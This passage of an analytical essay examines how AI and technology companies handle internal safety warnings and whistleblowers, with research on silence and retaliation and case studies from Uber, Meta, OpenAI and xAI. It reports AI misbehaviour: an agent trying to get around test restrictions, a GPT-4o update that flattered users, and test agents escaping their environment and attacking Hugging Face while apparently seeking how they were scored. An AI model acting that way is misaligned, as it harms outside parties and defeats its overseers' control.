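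AI testers could drift in the same way. Suppose an agent tries to get around its restrictions in one test run out of 500 and does no damage, so the team logs it as a known quirk. When the next model does it in one run out of 200, the team may treat it as the same quirk. A written threshold would help, because testers could compare the new result with the threshold instead of with the previous model's result. It would protect less if the company could change the threshold, as the Seoul commitments allow.

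### Deciding to speak

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, who study management, use "organizational silence" to mean the widespread withholding of concerns from superiors. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. MBA students are not typical workers, and most workplace concerns are about problems much smaller than a disaster, so these figures show that silence is common but not how often it hides a serious danger.

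Employees tend to stay silent because they expect speaking up to bring them trouble and change nothing. Morrison and Milliken argue that these beliefs spread as colleagues discuss a problem and conclude together that raising it would be unwise. Treating one employee badly for reporting a problem can therefore deter many others who have never reported one. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, add that silence can be sensible for an employee who expects her manager to react badly and then make her job harder.

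Employees who fear retaliation need a different remedy from those who think reporting is futile. Protection from dismissal may reassure a tester who is afraid of her manager, but it does nothing for one who expects her manager to release the model whatever she reports.

People overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. More than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct if they saw it, but fewer than half of those who do see it report it, according to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*. Ethisphere sells services to corporate ethics departments, so it gains if companies worry about this gap. Academic research also gives reason to distrust stated intentions. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people, and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace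 and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did.

Whistleblowing studies often ask students how they would respond to an imaginary fraud, but their answers may not predict what employees actually do. If a survey finds that people would be far more willing to report through an anonymous hotline, a real hotline may have a much smaller effect. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticizes scholars for repeating this worry since 2005 while doing little to test it.

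Figures on AI companies' staff are scarce. In June 2026 AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, was still recruiting for an anonymous survey it had developed with Coventry University. The survey is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Respondents volunteer and need not name their employer, and AIWI says it won't rank the companies. The results may therefore show what keeps employees quiet, but they will be a poor guide to how many keep quiet or at which companies.

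The evidence so far comes from interviews. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them and thought dismissal unlikely. People with complaints are probably more willing to talk to campaigners, so these interviews can't establish how common such views are, but the views do resemble what Morrison and Milliken found elsewhere.

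AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they wanted internal reporting channels. Other AI companies have published their whistleblowing policies and supported legal protections.

### What happens to those who speak

Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other punishment because of a report. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2023 survey, 46% of people worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had experienced it, the same share as in 2020, according to Jaclyn Jaeger. The survey measures retaliation as employees perceive it, as ECI's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) makes clear. An employee might wrongly blame a poor review on her report, or never find out that the report cost her a promotion. (The Initiative also links strong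 ethical cultures with "reducing wrongdoing by over 400%", which is arithmetically impossible, so its numbers call for some care.)

Whistleblowers in more prominent cases appear to fare worse. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable ones, whose cases dated from 1978 to 2020. They found retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases and career damage in 43% to 57%, giving ranges because the record was unclear for some people. Four of the 30 received death threats.

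In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the publicly named employees who exposed frauds (about 14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many also had to leave their industry, and some had to leave town. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine and received what was probably a payment to leave, but he said he wouldn't report the wrongdoing if he had it to do over again.

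The samples differ in too many ways to prove that retaliation is more common after a damaging public disclosure than after an ordinary complaint. The idea is plausible, since the company's share price fell by an average of 20% over about two days when one of these frauds came to light. None of the samples compares whistleblowers with similar employees who kept quiet, and some of the whistleblowers would have lost their jobs anyway. A vice-president at HealthSouth, one of the 17 or so, was himself sentenced to 27 months in prison, so losing his job was not simply a punishment for speaking. The samples also presumably leave out employees who stayed silent because they expected the worst retaliation, which would make the figures understate the risk.

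Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the context of a report may be the best predictor of retaliation. If so, retaliation depends more on where an employee works and for whom, which a company can change, than on what sort of person she is.

Outside auditors can suffer for speaking up too. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed it. The sample is small, but it gives reason for concern about the White House Accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor. An auditor who expects to lose a large client may phrase a bad finding gently.

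### Getting someone to listen, and then to act

On a call the evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The forecast was below freezing, and the rings that sealed the booster joints had been badly damaged on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which was thin because the rings had also leaked gas on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then paused the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

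People with authority heard the warning about the Challenger launch within hours and discussed it at length. The managers went ahead because the engineers could not prove that the launch was dangerous. If they had instead required proof that it was safe, the same thin evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground. A company that wants its testers' warnings to matter has to decide beforehand who must prove what, because just before a launch the burden of proof tends to fall on the person who wants to stop it.

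Most warnings never get this far up. A manager may not recognise a passing remark as a report, or may leave it out of her summary because it would embarrass her team. Training could help, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave all eight AI companies it assessed zero for training employees, managers and investigators, and zero for having an independent body certify that their whistleblowing systems work. A company may do better in practice than its written policy suggests, but employees have little besides that policy to help them decide whether to trust the system.

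A hotline, usually a phone line or web form, lets employees report wrongdoing without going through their manager. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using a hotline provider's data. Their main finding was that companies with hotlines that received more reports had less legal trouble. This surprises many executives, who tend to treat a busy hotline as a bad sign.

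NAVEX's account of the research, *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose hotline is used more than those of five out of six others. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* adds that government fines were also rarer and smaller. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams nevertheless wanted zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling its staff that the hotline exists.

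NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an incentive to publicise these results. It is also unclear how much of the difference the hotlines caused. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls, rapid growth or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less. Such companies would probably face more lawsuits regardless of what their employees reported. Still, a manager who hears about harassment early could plausibly deal with it before it leads to a lawsuit.

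The bigger difficulty in applying the hotline research to AI is that it covers different kinds of wrongdoing. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) mentions theft, harassment and financial manipulation, all of which can cost the company a great deal, so managers have good reason to act on such reports. A tester who reports that a model could help strangers attack a hospital is asking her managers to spend money mostly for other people's benefit, and the hotline research gives much less reason to expect that they will.

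### Hearing back

A tester who warns her company about a problem and hears nothing for three weeks can't tell whether the company is fixing it, has investigated and concluded she was mistaken, or has lost her email. She can drop the matter, which may teach her colleagues that reporting is pointless, or she can take it to someone else.

Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last one to an outsider. Relying on famous cases probably exaggerates this pattern, but Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study without this bias also found people moving towards more independent recipients as they kept reporting.

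AIWI has collected 16 cases from between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies anonymously took concerns to journalists. AIWI says that in each case internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. It picked these cases from a larger set and did not ask the companies for their side, so the companies may well have heard and answered some of the concerns.

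A reply can help the reporter even when it isn't the one she wanted. If a manager tells the tester that a second team repeated her test and could not reproduce the attack, she can check their method and may change her mind. If the company accepts her finding but has decided to release the model anyway, she knows that another email to the same manager is unlikely to help and that her next step is the board. Companies often can't disclose how they disciplined someone, but reports about a model seldom raise that problem.

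### Reports that are wrong

Employees who raise alarms are sometimes mistaken, and some have selfish motives. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares. He also offered his information to a short seller (an investor who makes money when shares fall), a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. Dyck and colleagues still credit him with bringing the alleged fraud to light. Of the cases with a named employee, 29% also involved a suit for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had fired these employees for reporting internally or the employees had reported in revenge for being fired.

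Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and a financial one in 27%, and a person can have both. Motive is a poor guide to accuracy, since a conscientious employee may have misread a graph, and a report made out of resentment may still be backed by documents.

These studies cannot show how often warnings are correct, because they leave out most of the incorrect ones. Beri and Baker included only whistleblowers who succeeded. Dyck and colleagues started with 501 investor lawsuits and dropped 285, including those that a court dismissed or the company settled for less than $3m. That is a sensible way to study how real fraud comes to light, but a manager who receives a new warning doesn't yet know whether it is correct.

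She may also be right to doubt it. Suppose one model release in 20 has a serious hidden danger, and testers flag 80% of the dangerous releases and 10% of the safe ones. (These figures are invented, like those in the hospital example.) Over 100 releases, the testers would give four correct warnings and nine or ten false ones. About 70% of their warnings would be wrong, even though they are good at their jobs.

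The filters in the hospital example cost $50m and spare the public $100m of expected harm. If only 30% of warnings are correct, fitting filters after every warning would be wasteful, because the average benefit would be $30m. But suppose the company could find out for $2m whether a warning is correct. Each correct warning would lead to a net gain of $50m for the public, or $15m averaged over all warnings, so investigating would be well worth the $2m.

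For the company, investigating the warning would not be worth the $2m. Even if the warning proved correct, the filters would save the company only $30m, so it would not buy them. The investigation would also create a document that could embarrass the company in court. A company that doesn't intend to pay for a repair has little financial reason to find out whether it needs one. This connects the two claims about self-regulation, because when a company seems not to have listened to a warning, the real reason may be the cost of acting on it.

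### From fraud to forecasts

When an employee reports fraud, it has already happened, and an investigator can usually check the claim against ledgers and emails. But many AI warnings are forecasts, and two competent testers can disagree about whether the same results show that a model makes an attack one percentage point more likely or five. Even if the true figure is five, there will usually be no extra attack, and the managers who ignored the warning will appear to have been right. The *Challenger* engineers were in much the same position until the launch.

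The conduct that worries an employee of an AI company is often legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing". An employee who thinks a legal release is reckless would have to argue that recklessness counts as wrongdoing. She may also struggle to find an official responsible for investigating it, whereas someone who discovers falsified financial accounts can go to a regulator that has investigated thousands of such cases.

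The effect of going public also depends on who is harmed. False accounts hurt investors, who sell their shares when they find out. The British research on financial penalties found that markets react much less when the victims have no dealings with the company. Exposing a danger to third parties may therefore cost a developer less than exposing a fraud. This could weaken its motive to retaliate, but also its motive to fix the problem.

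The finding that employees learn of problems early probably applies best to AI companies, because AI developers know far more about an unreleased model than anyone outside. Their employees may well fear speaking up too, though how strongly is less clear. A well-known AI researcher can find another job more easily than most of the fraud whistleblowers could, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and all of them may refuse to hire someone with a reputation for going to the press.

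Some AI warnings are much closer to ordinary fraud reports. An employee may know that her company skipped a test it claims to have run, or that a model crossed a threshold in the safety framework and the promised safeguards are missing. An investigator could check either claim without settling how dangerous the model is. A precise safety framework therefore gives employees much more that they can definitely report than a vague one does. Employees also need to know that the reporting policy covers violations of the framework. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 assessment, only three of the eight companies scored any points for provisions specific to AI safety, such as explicit protection for people who report that the company has violated its framework.

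## Documented warnings inside technology companies

Surveys and hotline data don't easily show what happens when an employee's warning threatens a launch date. Individual cases give more detail if the evidence behind them is good. The evidence for the six cases below ranges from a publicly available email to claims that no court has tested.

| The warning | Who received it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
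| Uber's self-driving tests were unsafe (2018) | The head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers | The email itself and a federal crash investigation |
| Facebook and Instagram were harming users (2019 to 2021) | Managers, up to the chief executive | Internal documents and testimony to Congress |
| An update to GPT-4o felt wrong (2025) | The people deciding on its launch | OpenAI's own published account |
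| A ChatGPT user might turn violent (2025) | OpenAI's leaders | Anonymous sources, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| Grok lacked safeguards (2024 to 2025) | A co-founder of xAI | Unproven claims in a lawsuit |
| OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests (before July 2026) | OpenAI executives | Messages that reporters read, and anonymous sources |

### Uber's test cars

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that tested Uber's self-driving cars, emailed seven executives and lawyers to warn them that the tests were unsafe. The Information published the email that December and reported that the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president for software. Each car carried a backup driver to take over if the software failed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues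 before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote that several of these drivers seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that the cars "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles".

He also said that one car had driven along a pavement for several metres and that another had avoided a crash only because the vehicle in the next lane swerved. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or even weeks. MyJoyOnline reports that he asked Uber to cut its test fleet by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately.

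That would have been expensive for a unit that needed driving data. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, Arizona, so an 85% cut there would have left six. The company had also been moving in the opposite direction. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

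Five days after the email, one of the Tempe cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it predicted a collision, braking could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

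The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of drivers, the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's light supervision of testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

Miller wrote that backup drivers rarely lost their jobs for repeated infractions, which doesn't quite match the records. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The larger problem was probably that Uber seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. It usually did so only after somebody had reported a driver, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked this driver's videos.

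It is less clear that managers ignored Miller's email. The five days between the email and the fatal crash were little time to redesign a testing programme, though Uber could have parked most of its cars in an afternoon. If it had done that in Tempe on 14 March, the car that killed the pedestrian would probably have been off the road. The incidents Miller described are better evidence of neglect than the five-day gap, because he said managers had already had the logs for some time.

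When the email became public, Uber told Fortune that its whole team was focused on returning to the road safely and that an internal safety review had included the information in the email (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Uber's response leaves open what the seven recipients did before the crash. Miller had left that same month for another job, according to Gizmodo Australia, so the case offers no evidence of retaliation.

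After the crash, Uber did much of what Miller had wanted. It stopped all road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in every car. It set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It closed the Tempe operation and reportedly settled with the victim's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Miller's proposals would almost certainly have cost Uber less than the crash did, so its managers seem to have misjudged their own interests, not just been indifferent to strangers.

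### Meta's researchers, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. (The company renamed itself Meta that October.) She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Most of the warnings in those pages came from other people, chiefly the company's own researchers. In 2019 some of them concluded that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Others found that a 2018 change to Facebook's feed, which promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares, also rewarded anger and division.

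These warnings reached the top of the company. The Journal reported that a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited the Instagram research. The documents also show that staff responded to the feed research by proposing to weaken the part of the ranking formula that did most to spread divisive posts. Facebook made this change for political and health content, but an employee recorded in 2020 that Zuckerberg would not extend it if that meant a material loss of the activity the formula was meant to encourage, which was the measure that mattered most to the business.

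Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook put profit before safety "just not true". The company objected that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that some of the research had involved as few as 40 teenagers. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in one study, more of the girls with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. These are fair objections to the claim that Instagram harms most teenagers, and a survey of people's impressions can't establish cause and effect, but a company that doubts a small study of a serious harm can pay for a larger one. The objections also have no bearing on the decision about the feed.

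On the day of Haugen's testimony, Arturo Béjar sent a warning to Zuckerberg and other executives. Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, had returned in 2019 as a consultant on the well-being of Instagram's users. He reported a survey in which about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. He wanted Meta to give teenagers an easy way to report an advance and to set goals based on what they experienced, rather than on counts of posts that broke its rules.

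A reporting button is cheap to build. The bigger drawback for Meta was presumably that it would have adopted a measure on which it looked much worse. Béjar told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied to his warning, and that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met him but little changed. Meta answered that surveys and counts of rule-breaking measure different things and that it had introduced more than 30 tools to protect teenagers. In September 2024 it made teenagers' accounts private by default and restricted who could message them. Dozens of American states had sued the company by then, so it is hard to know how much Béjar's warning contributed to these changes.

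People disagree about what Haugen's documents mean, but nobody seriously disputes that they are genuine. This puts outsiders in a better position than if they had to decide whom to believe.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

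Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This warning was much vaguer than Miller's. It mostly concerned tone and style, and none of the testers specifically identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery then.

The people deciding on the launch had good results from the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. To hold it back, OpenAI would have had to give up an apparent improvement because of a few people's negative impressions. The New York Times reported that November that users were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day with the new version, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

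User approval is a poor test for flattery, because people tend to approve of being flattered. The testers noticed something that could not be seen in the figures, but nobody had decided beforehand how much weight to give their unease. OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the figures were good.

A company has little reason to invent a mistake of this kind, so its admission is good evidence that the testers objected and that managers overruled them. But OpenAI wrote the only detailed account and did not specify how many testers objected or how strongly. "Slightly off" may understate what some of them thought.

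### The account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had been worried about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025, when an automated system flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

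Here, a call to the police would have been very little burden for OpenAI, and the main burden would have fallen on other users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's staff see 1,000 accounts like this one in a year, and the owners of two of them will go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 1,000, police will turn up at the homes of 998 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking out of morbid curiosity. If it reports only those with a definite plan, it may miss both attackers.

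OpenAI's policy was to inform the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and it said the account had not met this threshold. It was also concerned about users' privacy and the distress that needless police visits could cause. After the attack, it contacted the police. It later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. OpenAI thus came close to conceding that the old threshold was too high, although anyone revising a threshold after an attack would make sure the new one covered that case. OpenAI also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

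Nobody can know whether a report would have saved anyone. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, so they might have done nothing new with OpenAI's information, or it might have led them to act. The Journal relied on anonymous sources for the internal debate, but OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and had considered telling the police. The case is reasonable evidence that managers overruled a warning, but poor evidence that they did so for money.

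### The engineer who sued xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and became one of its technical leaders within months. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He claims that he repeatedly complained about the lack of safeguards on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that xAI fired him for it in September 2025. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, with possible results ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

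Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, received the warnings. By Kim's account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba disregarded Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba then dismissed him abruptly, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. If this is true, one manager blocked a warning that others at the company might have welcomed. The reported claims don't include an estimate of how much money or time the safeguards would have required.

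All of this is Kim's account, and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment. A dismissal that follows a complaint may have another cause. Kim seeks unspecified damages, and he filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned share listing, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced the previous week that he would be its president. None of this makes his claims false, since someone with a good case would also file when the defendant had reason to settle.

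The Future of Life Institute found a gap in xAI's release procedure. This is consistent with Kim's description of the company, but it is not evidence of why he lost his job. A trial could settle that question if it produced the messages between him and Ba.

### The unmonitored tests and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI had not told them to. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

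Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 29 September 2026).

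The executives answered the warning and gave a reason, so "ignored" in the headline is not quite accurate. Their answer is in one way more damaging, because it shows that they saw the warning. They understood that better monitoring would take time and decided that the release date mattered more.

The warning also seems to have been accurate. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Tracing an attack takes time, but a company watching its tests closely would have had a good chance of noticing hundreds of agents breaking into other people's computers. Closer monitoring could have shortened the attack, though it might not have stopped the first intrusion.

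Better monitoring and security required a lot of computing power, according to OpenAI's later estimate. In August the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters article. Before the attack, though, OpenAI could have started with a much smaller step, such as monitoring only its hacking tests more closely.

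OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster". His statement, as quoted by DT Next, which republished the article, did not deny that the exchange took place. The emails make the account stronger evidence than the usual anonymous complaint, though readers have to trust the reporters' choice of passages. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.

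Five people told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker had stolen details of GPT-4. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the environments where researchers stress-test models. OpenAI told Reuters that it now carries out such reviews and keeps its most sensitive work under strict access controls.

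These older complaints complicate the claim that companies neglect harms simply because outsiders bear them. Theft of its research would hurt OpenAI, so it had a strong financial reason to listen, yet some staff came away thinking that its managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the pressure to move quickly can lead a company to neglect precautions that would protect itself as well as those that would protect outsiders.

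Outsiders who reported flaws in OpenAI's systems had similar trouble. In July the security company Hacktron showed that it could break in. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, at first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point, but he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, used the official channel to report a bug that exposed users' chat logs on a compromised device. The report made no progress until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded well.

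OpenAI's managers have also acted on warnings from staff. The day before the Times published its article, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised.

### Two resignations and a dismissal

David Robinson spent more than three years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his earlier role as leading transparency work on the safety team. Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens safeguards when problems appear, and that this is no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup, so that one person's mistake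 couldn't cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Financial Express. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company that stops work after a serious incident may still be too careless to prevent the next one. Robinson thought the problem was the culture more than specific rules.

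Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that the leading companies did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody had given them. He called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He has also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express reports that Anthropic later put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, so his main disagreement with the company may be over what to do in the meantime rather than the danger itself.

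Both men know the companies from the inside and gave up good jobs before criticising them, but their public arguments are about how the whole industry works. Unlike Miller's email, these arguments do not contain a specific warning that a particular manager received and set aside, so it is hard to use them as evidence of how managers respond.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had objected to a planned product launch and raised concerns about child safety within the previous few weeks, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies this. The order of events is compatible with either account, and no independent finding is publicly available.

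### Why the cases give no rate

In five of the six cases the warning reached people who could have acted on it, and in the sixth Kim says he told a company co-founder. A better hotline would therefore have done little for Miller or the two OpenAI employees. But this pattern may reflect which warnings leave records more than how companies work. An email to seven executives survives for years and can be leaked to a reporter. If a tester mentions a worry to her manager over lunch and he forgets it, there is no record of the warning.

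Reporters also tend to start from a disaster and look for people who predicted it, as they did after the Tempe crash and the attack on Hugging Face. In a company with hundreds or thousands of employees, somebody has usually warned about most things. The correct warning looks obvious in hindsight, but the manager who received it may have received 40 warnings that month, most of them about problems that never arose.

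Warnings that companies heed rarely become news because no harm follows. If Uber had grounded its cars on 14 March 2018, the pedestrian would probably have crossed the road safely and few people outside the company would have heard of Robbie Miller's warning. The public knows about the concerns over GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks and had to explain why it wouldn't. When a company quietly fixes a model before announcing it, outsiders see no change of plans to ask about.

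Counting scandals does not show what share of internal warnings a company neglects, and adding more cases to these six would not help. Suppose employees at one company raise 1,000 serious concerns in a year, employees at another raise 100, and managers at each neglect 50. The first company neglects 5% of its warnings and the second neglects 50%. If one in ten of the neglected warnings ends in a harm that makes the news, the public will see five scandals at each company.

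The bias runs in both directions. Managers can neglect a warning without an accident following, as NASA's did on several shuttle flights before *Challenger*, and those cases stay hidden as well. Others stay hidden because the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement or is afraid. Public cases are therefore a small, unrepresentative share of the neglected warnings and an even smaller share of the heeded ones, and nobody knows the size of either share.

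The six cases also do not support a ranking of companies. Three concern OpenAI, but OpenAI makes the most widely used chatbot, reporters watch it closely, and the company itself published the account of the GPT-4o update. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Their employees may not have raised an alarm beforehand, or their warnings may never have become public.

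There is some evidence that objections from staff work more often than the scandals suggest. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more people to put pressure on AI companies, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure has achieved a lot for modest effort. He gives two reasons: many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies are afraid of losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. The second reason is plausible for researchers whom several rivals would readily hire, but less so for Uber's backup drivers. The pressure Wiblin describes is also often public, unlike an email to an executive.

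Warnings that become public before anyone knows the outcome are more useful, because nobody could have selected them in hindsight. Late in 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Outsiders can now watch whether the companies release those models, and with what safeguards, but they still can't compare this warning with the ones that never became public.

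Only someone with access to a company's internal reports could work out how often its managers act on safety concerns. An auditor could draw 100 concerns at random from the past year, check what managers did about each one, and ask the people who raised them whether the record was accurate. This method would miss concerns that employees decided not to write down.

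## Contracts, equity and confidentiality: how employees are kept quiet

Some of the people an auditor would want to ask about old warnings have signed contracts that limit what they can say. Such a contract can deter an employee from speaking, because she knows in advance what she might lose, whereas retaliation punishes her after she has spoken.

### What each instrument does

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees from revealing information the company has not made public. Almost every technology company uses one, and the wording can be very broad. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. If managers said openly around the office that they didn't care whether their AI systems made fair decisions, an employee could not repeat this outside the company, even though a competitor would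 learn nothing from it about how the systems work.

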